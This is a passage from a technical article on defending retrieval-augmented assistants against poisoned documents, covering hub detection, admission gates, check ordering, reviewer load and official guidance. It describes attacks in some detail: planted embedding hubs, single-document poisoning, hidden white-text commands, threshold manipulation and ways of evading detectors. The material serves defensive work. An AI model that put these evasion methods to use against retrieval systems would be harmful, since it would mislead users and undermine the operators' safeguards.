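where $\lVert x\rVert$ and $\lVert y\rVert$ are the points' distances from the centre. Suppose most documents are 10 units from the centre. Any two of them are then about √200, or 14.1 units, apart. A document only 8 units from the centre is about √164, or 12.8 units, from each of the others. It is nearer to all of them than they are to one another, whatever its subject. Deleting it doesn't help, because the next most central document becomes a hub instead.

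Hubs arise for a slightly different reason under cosine similarity, which ignores distance and compares only directions. Real embeddings mostly point roughly the same way, so a document that points in the average direction is moderately similar to everything. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, there would be no average direction and no hubs. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this on HotpotQA with three embedding models. A document in the average direction would be 0.23 to 0.24 more similar to another document than a randomly chosen document would be.

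A planted hub can be much stronger than a natural one. In the image experiment mentioned earlier, from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), the most common natural hub ranked first for only 102 of the 25,000 test queries. The planted hub ranked first for more than 21,000, with no similar images around it.

### Counting how often each document appears

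The Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source tool from Cisco, looks for documents that the retriever returns suspiciously often. Habler and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. Collect sample queries from random documents, the centres of document clusters and, where available, real user questions.
2. Run every query and count how often each document appears in the top 20, with more weight for higher places.
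3. Compare each document's count with the median.
4. Check whether the queries that return the document come from unrelated topics.
5. Combine the results into one score and flag the highest-scoring documents.

The third step uses the median because a strong hub distorts the mean. Suppose nine documents appear 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 400 times. The mean is 54 and the standard deviation is 122, so the hub is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 11 and the median distance from it is 1, so the hub is 389 times as far from the median as a typical document.

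For the topic check, the tool sorts the queries into $C$ clusters and calculates

$$S(d)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the document's appearances that come from cluster $c$. With four clusters, a refund page that gets 90% of its appearances from questions about returns and 10% from questions about deliveries scores 0.23. A document that appears equally often for all four scores 1. In Habler and colleagues' tests, hubs aimed at all queries averaged 0.92, while hubs aimed at one topic averaged 0.06, so this check helps only against the general kind.

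The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 photographs. When the tool flagged 0.2% of a collection, or ten items, it found nine of the ten hubs. When it flagged 20 items, it found all ten hubs and wrongly flagged ten harmless photographs. In a test on text, they planted five hubs among 5,000 passages from the finance corpus FiQA, and those hubs were the five highest-scoring documents.

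Habler and colleagues optimised the hubs directly as embeddings, without finding a text or picture that would produce them. The hubs were therefore probably stronger than most real ones, which would make them easier to detect by counting. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector.

Flagging a fixed share of documents creates work even when nobody is attacking. At 0.1%, a million clean web passages from MS-MARCO would give reviewers 1,000 harmless documents. All of these scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. A company could therefore flag only documents that score above 10, but it should check this threshold on its own corpus because the planted hubs' scores came from much smaller collections.

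Chang, Habler and Narajala, who introduced the tool on Cisco's blog, recommend scanning each flagged document for malicious content. Scanning should help with hubs that carry commands or phishing links, but not with hubs that carry false statements.

### Scoring a document before it enters

Cisco's tool scans documents that are already in the index, so a hub can reach users until the next scan. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, from June 2026, Pathak and Sharma tested an admission gate that scores each document first. The gate keeps a fixed set of test queries and asks how many of them would return the new document among their top ten results:

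$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(d,q_j)>\tau_j\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of test queries, and $\tau_j$ is the similarity between query $q_j$ and its current tenth result. The term in the sum is 1 if the new document would beat that result and 0 if it wouldn't. In this example with five test queries, bold marks the places where the new document would enter the top ten:

| Test query | Similarity of tenth result | New refund page | Planted hub |
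|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a laptop? | 0.82 | **0.88** | **0.84** |
| Where can visitors park? | 0.79 | 0.58 | **0.81** |
| Who approves travel costs? | 0.80 | 0.61 | **0.83** |
| How do I reset my password? | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| When is payday? | 0.77 | 0.57 | **0.80** |
| Score | | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |

The hub isn't the best match for the laptop question, but it scores higher because it is a fairly good match for nearly everything.

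Scores are much lower with thousands of test queries. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 queries on a corpus of 100,000 finance, medicine and science documents, and set the threshold so that the gate would flag 1% of randomly chosen harmless documents. The threshold was 0.07%, or about four of the 5,571 queries.

The gate caught every general hub that the researchers made directly as an embedding. It also caught every hub aimed at one topic in the main test, and at least 92% of the weaker ones that still worked. When the researchers had to produce the hubs as text, the gate caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run. These texts were nonsensical strings of words, so a perplexity filter might well catch some that the gate missed. With one of the five embedding models tested, the gate caught only 58% of the topic hubs.

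Its false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of document:

| Harmless documents | Number tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the corpus | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0% |
| Naturally popular documents | 1,000 | 86.2% |

The popular documents were the 1% that the retriever returned most often. The method makes a high rate almost inevitable, because a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% of harmless documents will mostly flag the most popular ones. On a second corpus of general web and encyclopedia text, the rate was 94%. In a company, some of these documents will be accidental hubs, but others will be pages that answer common questions, such as the refund policy. The gate should therefore quarantine flagged documents for a quick review.

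The gate adds little delay. Scoring a document and updating the thresholds took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to ingest it, or 3.1%. Computing the embedding took most of the rest. Scoring time stayed flat as the index grew to a million entries, because the gate compares each new document with the test queries rather than the whole corpus.

For comparison, Pathak and Sharma considered a provenance-only gate that refused every document from an untrusted source. It stopped all the planted hubs, because none had a trusted source, but its false positive rate is the share of harmless documents from untrusted sources. If 2,000 of 10,000 harmless documents came from untrusted sources such as tickets and web pages, the rate would be 20%. To keep it at 1%, a company would need to trust the sources of 99% of its harmless documents.

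Provenance looks more useful for sorting the documents that the hub gate flags. A company that adds 10,000 documents a month could expect about 100 flags. It could admit the flagged policy pages at once and send the tickets and web pages to a reviewer. However, this would let in a hub planted as a policy page through a stolen staff account. Pathak and Sharma recommend combining the two controls but have not tested the combination.

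### Choosing the test queries

A hub detector can find only the hubs that its test queries return. Li and colleagues tested a simple version that used a sample of stored documents as queries and counted how often each document was returned. It ignored documents that no query returned, took the median count of the others, and removed any document with more than twice that count. On HotpotQA, the check cut the share of top-ten places filled by planted entries from 77% to 7% and removed few useful documents.

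In another test on the same corpus, the planted entries lay close to typical questions, whose embeddings differed from those of the stored documents. The check reduced the planted entries' share only from 93% to 92%. A short question about returning a laptop and a formal policy paragraph on the same subject may mean nearly the same thing, but a retriever may give them somewhat different embeddings because they are written differently.

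Real questions from the assistant's logs are therefore the best test queries, and using more of them is better. Pathak and Sharma compared their gate's scores with a full count over all their questions. The rank correlation was 0.77 with their standard set and 0.92 with 8,000 test queries. Habler and colleagues used only documents and cluster centres as test queries and still found nearly all the hubs, so a mismatch between test queries and real questions doesn't always prevent detection. Li and colleagues' attack was also much larger, with planted entries equal to about 1% of the corpus.

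Their attack wrote embeddings straight into the database, without needing a text that would produce them. This can happen when a company downloads a dataset with ready-made embeddings. Recomputing the embeddings from the text would remove any that don't match.

### The dispute over checks for each topic

A hub aimed at one topic, such as medical advice, might dominate the results for that topic and still look ordinary in a count over all queries. Habler and colleagues therefore recommend counting separately for each topic. Their test included ten planted topic hubs and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. The tool could flag only ten documents, and all ten it flagged were harmless hubs. When the researchers ran only queries from the targeted topic, the tool found all ten planted hubs.

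Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from a separate check. It caught no additional hubs made as embeddings with any of five embedding models. It caught 85% of hubs made as text, compared with 91% for the ordinary gate. With one model, it also wrongly flagged 33% of definitions and overviews.

They explain this by the way embeddings crowd together. The average question on each topic points in roughly the same direction as the average question overall, so moving a document towards one topic also moves it towards the others. When they tried to build hubs that appeared in results for only one topic, making a hub appear less often for other topics also made it appear less often for its target topic. One hub appeared in the results for 59% of its target topic's questions and 6.6% of all test queries. Another appeared for only 25% of its topic's questions, but still for 1.1% of all test queries,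 about 15 times the threshold.

The low threshold probably matters too. Each topic with any questions had about 15 test queries, so a hub that appeared for a third of them would exceed the limit of about four.

The two results can be reconciled. In Cisco's test, the overall count ranked the planted hubs high, with an AUC of 0.995. In a corpus of 5,000 documents, that would put about 25 harmless documents above a typical planted hub. The tool missed the hubs because its list had only ten places, as Habler and colleagues say. Pathak and Sharma's gate instead flags every document above its threshold, however many there are. A separate count for each topic therefore makes sense when reviewers can look at only a fixed number of documents, but otherwise a longer list would probably work just as well.

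Pathak and Sharma found one exception. COVID-19 research papers made up about a third of their corpus, but only 50 of the 10,200 questions were about them, and their subject was far from the others in embedding space. A hub on this subject could dominate it and get past both versions of the gate. The separate check did even worse than the ordinary one, because genuine papers on such a narrow subject also appear together very often. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking the source of documents in such areas. Adding more test queries on the subject might also help, since the gate had so few.

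### One document aimed at one question

A document written for a single question avoids all these counts. Suppose a customer files one ticket that says laptops can be returned for 90 days. The ticket would rank in the top ten for the laptop question and perhaps one or two similar ones, as any genuine ticket about returns would. Pathak and Sharma exclude such attacks from their study, and Habler and colleagues warn that their tool may miss documents that appear for few queries. GuardRAG looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved passages, but Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may be too weak when the retriever returns only a few poisoned documents.

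Mohanty and colleagues cite a single-document attack, CorruptRAG, that succeeded 86% to 98% of the time on three datasets when no defence was in place. They had expected their own defence, which combines trust ranking with a vote among three models, to work as long as less than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. When they measured it, it failed at 21%, 25% or 56%, depending on the corpus. If a system retrieves five passages, a single poisoned one makes up 20%, just under the lowest of those thresholds.

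Attackers can also get the document retrieved with little difficulty. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues got a single planted text retrieved almost every time across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models. Rephrasing the user's question, filtering by perplexity and masking random words all failed to stop the attack once the attacker adapted. The researchers did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that re-rank the results with a second model.

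Other controls can still catch a single document, because they don't depend on how many there are. Which one has a chance depends on what the document contains:

| Content of the planted document | Control that may catch it |
|---|---|
| Text that readers can't see | Comparison of the rendered page with the extracted text |
| A command to the assistant | Scanner for injected instructions |
| Meaningless words that raise its similarity | Perplexity filter, unless the attacker has adapted the text |
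| A figure that contradicts the policy page | Comparison of amounts across sources |
| A false claim about policy in a customer's ticket | Rule that keeps tickets out of policy answers |

The hardest case is a fluent false statement from an account the company trusts, on a subject no other document covers. The ingestion checks described so far would detect little wrong with it.

A check at answer time may help when other retrieved documents disagree with the false one. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a method that answers the question from all the retrieved documents, then again with each one left out in turn. It flags a document if leaving it out substantially changes the answer's meaning or makes the model more certain. With five retrieved documents, the model runs six times instead of once. The method has not yet been tested against PoisonedRAG.

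A genuine document could also fail this test. If only one page gives the refund period, leaving it out will change the answer just as leaving out a false ticket would. An attacker who plants two tickets with the same false period might avoid the test, because when either one is left out, the other still gives that period.

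## Running the controls together

A scanner for injected commands misses a fluent ticket that makes false claims, and a cluster check usually misses a single page with white text on a white background, so a company needs several checks. Since a document has to pass all of them, their order has little effect on what they catch but greatly affects the cost of running them.

### The order of the checks

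*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a framework called the AI Security Pyramid of Pain, which ranks controls by robustness. Such a ranking may help a company decide which controls to build first. For the running order, it matters more what each check costs and what it needs:

| Step | What it needs | Rough cost per document |
|---|---|---|
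| 1. Source and signature | The file as it arrived, the account and the write path | A hash and a few lookups |
| 2. File type and structure | The original file | Under 0.3 seconds for a PDF |
| 3. Rendering and OCR, for files that step 2 flags | The original file and the extracted text | 20 seconds |
| 4. Text scanners | The original and the cleaned text | 0.01 seconds (PromptGuard) to 0.6 seconds (DataSentinel) |
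| 5. Embedding checks | The embedding, the rest of the corpus and arrival times | About a millisecond for the hub gate |
| 6. Review of flagged documents | All the earlier results | A few minutes of somebody's time |

The embedding checks are among those that need the least compute, but they have to run after the text is cleaned. If the software embeds a page before removing its white text, the embedding will reflect words that readers can't see.

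The structural scan in step 2 saves time because rendering is slow. If the scan passes 7% of 10,000 PDFs on to rendering, about the share of academic papers that Liu and Ming's scanner flagged, the two steps take just under five hours on one machine. Rendering all 10,000 would take 56 hours.

*Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends much the same order. A company should use trusted sources where it can. For files from other sources, software converts each file to a PDF, reads the text back from an image of the page, and can then pass it to a trained classifier. AWS also suggests using language-identification software to check for encoded text, such as a command written in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The software usually gives a page of ordinary English a high confidence score, so a low score may mean that the page contains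 encoded strings. Source code and lists of part numbers would probably trigger this test too.

Only a clear failure should end the process early. If the finance department signs all its pages and one arrives with an invalid signature, the gate can refuse it without scanning it. But a valid signature shouldn't exempt a page from the later steps, because someone with hlund's stolen password may be able to produce one. When a check flags a document without refusing it, the remaining checks should still run, since the reviewer will need their results.

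The company also has to rescan the whole corpus periodically, because groups can form slowly and a new version of a scanner may recognise an attack that the old one missed. At the speed that Jin and colleagues measured on FiQA, PromptGuard would scan the 2.68 million documents of Natural Questions in about ten hours, so a monthly rescan is practical. The rescan should report only new flags so that reviewers don't get the same harmless documents every month.

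### What the reviewer sees and who decides

Suppose the gate had held tmeyer's edit to the refund page in June. The reviewer would need something like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the hold | The refund period differs from the one in other documents |
| Changed text | "30 days" became "90 days" |
| Rendered page compared with extracted text | No difference |
| Source | tmeyer, verified login, no earlier edits to policy pages |
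| Nearest documents | Last year's policy (30 days) and three recent tickets (90 days) |
| Logged questions that would retrieve it | 12, all about returns |
| Answers that have already used it | None |

With this information, most reviewers could decide in a minute or two. They would learn very little from a bare score of 0.87. Reviewers should also read the document as plain text instead of a language model's summary, because a command hidden in the document could change the summary.

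Security staff can judge white text or a command to the assistant, but they may not know how long customers have to return a laptop, so hlund, who owns the page, decides whether the return period is correct. Nobody should release a document flagged for an edit made from their own account, so if the edit came from hlund's login, a second person has to confirm it through another channel.

While an edit waits for review, the assistant should keep using the previous version of the page. New tickets can stay out of retrieval. The company also needs a rule for flags that nobody reviews in time, and the safe choice is to continue the hold. When the reviewer decides, the software should store the decision with the document's hash so that rescans can skip the document until somebody changes it.

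### The review load on Natural Questions

AWS says that checking every document by hand isn't feasible at scale. Reviewing only the flagged documents can also be too much work. On Natural Questions, CleanBase flags 452 of the 500 documents planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, but it also flags 48,266 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

At two minutes per flag, one person would need 1,624 hours, or about 40 working weeks, to find 452 poisoned documents. After a few days of only false alarms, most reviewers would probably start clicking "release" without reading.

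The company can reduce this by reviewing only flags on new documents. Suppose it has already cleared the older part of the corpus, 1% of the harmless documents arrived this month, and the attacker planted all 500 poisoned documents in the same month. Suppose also that a fifth of the new harmless documents, but all of the poisoned ones, came from low-trust sources such as tickets and web pages. If the error rates stay the same, the load looks like this:

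| Flags that go to a reviewer | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 48,266 | 452 | 0.9% | 1,624 hours |
| New documents | 483 | 452 | 48% | 31 hours |
| New documents from low-trust sources | 97 | 452 | 82% | 18 hours |

The share of correct flags is higher in the last row than in the first because poisoned documents make up more of what the check examines, not because the check is more accurate. If the attacker spreads the 500 documents evenly over 100 months, five arrive each month, and the share of correct flags on new documents falls back to 0.9%. The reviewer still has far less to read each month.

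Reviewing only low-trust sources also misses poisoned documents that arrive through trusted accounts. If 100 of the 500 poisoned documents come through stolen staff accounts, nobody reviews them, and the overall miss rate rises from 9.6% to 28%. In both cases, CleanBase still has to compare the new documents with the whole corpus, because a new ticket may complete a group with two older ones.

The alternative is to remove every flagged document automatically, as Jin and colleagues did. They scored each answer from the assistant by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference answer, with 100 being a perfect match. Across the six corpora, the average score on ordinary questions was 74.7 before removal and 75.1 after. On questions written from wrongly flagged documents, it fell only from 83.4 to 82.8, even though the retriever found the source document for about nine fewer questions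 in every 100.

This is good evidence that a repetitive corpus can lose some documents without much harm. Three of the six corpora come from Wikipedia, where several articles often contain the same fact. However, the score is a poor test for wrong numbers. "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days" have very similar embeddings, so an answer with the wrong refund period could still score well.

Automatic removal therefore seems reasonable for a large web crawl, where losing 48,000 pages in 2.68 million may hardly matter. It is a bad idea for policy pages, since each may be the only source for its subject. A company with both could quarantine flagged web pages automatically and send flagged policy pages to their owners.

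### Why error rates don't multiply

If one check misses 10% of poisoned documents and another misses 20%, the two together miss 2% only if they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely.

A perplexity filter misses a single well-written ticket with a false refund period because the prose is fluent, and an injection classifier probably misses it because it contains no command. Each check may have a good average detection rate, but the chance that both miss this ticket is close to 100%.

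The published error rates for white-box PoisonedRAG on FEVER leave a wide range of possible results. PromptGuard missed 50.4% of the poisoned documents and CleanBase missed 66.0%. Multiplying gives 33%, but the two rates alone allow anything in these ranges:

| | PromptGuard | CleanBase | Flag if either does | Flag only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents missed | 50.4% | 66.0% | 16.4% to 50.4% | 66.0% to 100% |
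| Harmless documents flagged | 36.4% | 3.4% | 36.4% to 39.8% | 0% to 3.4% |

In the worst case, CleanBase misses every document that PromptGuard misses, so adding it catches nothing new. The table also shows why a company can't simply keep adding checks, since false positives accumulate if any single check can hold a document, and misses accumulate if several checks have to agree.

Averaging miss rates over different attacks can hide a correlation between the checks. On FEVER, PromptGuard and CleanBase both caught every document from an attack that combines several known injection tricks. If half of the poisoned documents came from that attack and half from white-box PoisonedRAG, PromptGuard would miss 25.2% overall and CleanBase 33.0%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both would miss 8.3% of the documents. But all the misses come from the white-box half, so even if the checks failed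 independently within that half, both would miss 16.6% of the total, twice the estimate.

Jin and colleagues did measure one combination directly. They cleaned the corpus with CleanBase and answered questions with MetaSecAlign, a language model fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. Against white-box PoisonedRAG, the average attack success rates were:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
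| None | 58.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | 43.0% |
| CleanBase | 29.5% |
| Both | 24.7% |

If each defence had removed the same share of successful attacks with or without the other, the last figure would have been 21.8%. The difference is small, and some of it may be due to ordinary mistakes by the model, since 6.3% of answers still matched the attacker's after CleanBase had removed every poisoned document in the simplest attack. It is more disappointing that the second defence added so little to the first.

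Other combinations have also let attacks through. Raji's attack still succeeded 10% of the time with five controls running, and in TriShieldRAG the later layers gave no protection once the poisoned documents had passed the text check. A company can measure how well its own checks work together by running all of them on the same set of planted documents and counting how many get past every one.

### Recalibrating and protecting the baseline

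Changing the embedding model can disable the embedding checks without a visible error. When CleanBase used ANCE embeddings, it missed nearly all the poisoned documents on Natural Questions but also raised two thirds fewer false alarms, which reviewers might well have seen as an improvement. A sudden drop in flags after an upgrade is therefore a reason to test the check.

After such a change, the company has to re-embed the whole corpus and recalculate every threshold that depends on the old embeddings. For arrival monitoring, it has to redraw the regions and work out their normal rates from the stored ingestion times. It could also keep the detector's embedding model and upgrade only the one used for search. New chunk sizes and a new extractor also require a test, because both change the text that the software embeds.

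Thresholds can also go wrong when the software calculates them from the documents it is checking. In the earlier CleanBase example, the links had a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the threshold was 0.85. Suppose someone loads hundreds of copies of a form letter, and one link in ten now joins two letters with a similarity of 0.97. The mean rises to about 0.73 and the standard deviation to about 0.10, which raises the threshold to about 0.97. The software then misses the three fake tickets, which have similarities between 0.89 and 0.93.

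An attacker could cause the same shift on purpose. The company should therefore calculate the threshold from documents it has already reviewed, store the result, and have a person approve any change. It should keep a copy of the baseline where the accounts that add documents can't write to it.

### Covering every write path and testing with markers

The checks protect the index only from documents that pass through them. An engineer may load a test file straight into the database, or a new connector may go live before anyone routes it through the checks. In AWS's design, uploads go into one storage area and the knowledge base reads from another, which contains only the cleaned text. The same separation works in any pipeline if only the account that runs the checks can write to the index.

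The software can confirm that this arrangement works by comparing the chunks in the index with the gate's list of approvals each night. Any chunk without an approval must have bypassed the gate.

To test the checks themselves, a company can plant harmless markers. These are documents about something that doesn't exist, such as a warranty of 11 months on an invented printer. Real customers won't ask about that printer, so the marker does no damage if it gets through. Li used unique strings in much the same way to find out which parts of a file each extractor reads. A useful set would include:

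- one marker in white text, to test the comparison of page and text
- a harmless command, such as an instruction to end the answer with a made-up word
- five differently worded documents that give the same false warranty, to test the cluster check
- five more that arrive within an hour on another invented subject, to test the arrival alarm
- at least one plain marker through every write path, to confirm that the gate records it

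The team should keep the list of markers outside the corpus and remove each marker from the corpus after the test. Test documents shouldn't cover real subjects, because one with a false refund period is a poisoned document for as long as the assistant can retrieve it.

Small tests leave considerable uncertainty about the miss rate. If the gate catches 20 markers out of 20, the true miss rate for such documents could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches 100 out of 100, the limit is about 3%. Markers written by the company's own staff are also likely to be easier to catch than documents written by someone trying to evade the checks.

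### What official guidance recommends

Professional bodies were recommending ingestion checks before there was much research on them. Huang (2023), in *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, told companies to validate and sanitise data before ingestion. The article appeared three months before PoisonedRAG and doesn't explain how to recognise a poisoned document. Most of its other measures, such as encryption and access control, keep intruders out of the database, but they don't stop a poisoned ticket submitted through the normal channel. Huang also recommends backups. A company can restore a damaged corpus from a backup made before the poisoning, and can use the provenance records to date the poisoning.

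The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, covers retrieval corpora in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It tells companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the corpus regularly for hidden codes and poisoning, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. In its example, a job applicant hides a command in white text in a résumé. OWASP suggests using extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. These two requirements conflict, because an extractor that ignores formatting is likely to return the white text along with everything else, while a scanner has to examine the formatting to find it.

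The most detailed advice comes from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It deals mostly with the data that developers use to train models, so not all of it suits a retrieval corpus. The table compares some common recommendations with the experiments described so far:

| Recommendation | Who makes it | What the experiments suggest |
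|---|---|---|
| Use only trusted sources | OWASP, AWS, NSA | Stops many outsiders, but loses useful tickets and web pages and doesn't stop stolen accounts |
| Look for hidden text | OWASP, AWS | Works well |
| Have the author sign every revision | NSA | Shows whose key approved a change, not whether it is true |
| Remove statistical outliers | NSA | Works poorly, since poisoned documents often look ordinary |
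| Trust web claims that many sites repeat | NSA | Helps only if the sites are really independent |
| Treat abrupt change as a likely attack | NSA | Flags product launches and misses slow insertion |

The recommendation about repeated claims needs particular care. The NSA suggests that a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to poison many of them. But the same document reports that someone could poison one well-known image dataset by buying about $60 worth of expired web domains. In a retrieval corpus, repetition is often part of the attack, and five tickets with the same false refund period would look like agreement.

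The NSA's advice on the timing of copies transfers better. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make an edit just before the copy, leaving editors little time to correct it. The agencies recommend randomising the order of the copying, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. A connector that crawls the same pages at two o'clock every night has the same weakness. It could vary the time, or fetch each page twice a few days apart and admit only text that appears in both versions.

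RAND recommends trust filters and scores for documents, based on signals such as citation counts and the author's institution. It lists commercial products but gives no figures on how well they work. Few pages on a company wiki have citations to count, and Karunanidhi's results show that a trust score can block correct answers as well as poisoned text. None of this guidance gives a false positive rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how many reviewers it will need.

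For its 2026 list, OWASP compared its experts' votes with 7,714 recorded incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone, but it stayed first because the votes count for three quarters of the ranking. OWASP attributes the gap to successful defences. That may be right, but poisoned answers can also go unnoticed and therefore unrecorded. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth, with no change in what the entry covers.

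The newer guidance puts more weight on limiting the damage. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the list, its founder, Steve Wilson, says that security has to assume AI will sometimes be fooled, and that companies need enforceable limits on what these systems can access, decide and do. The measured results support this, since every combination of checks described here let some attacks through. For example, a customer service assistant could be allowed to quote the refund policy but need an employee to approve each refund.
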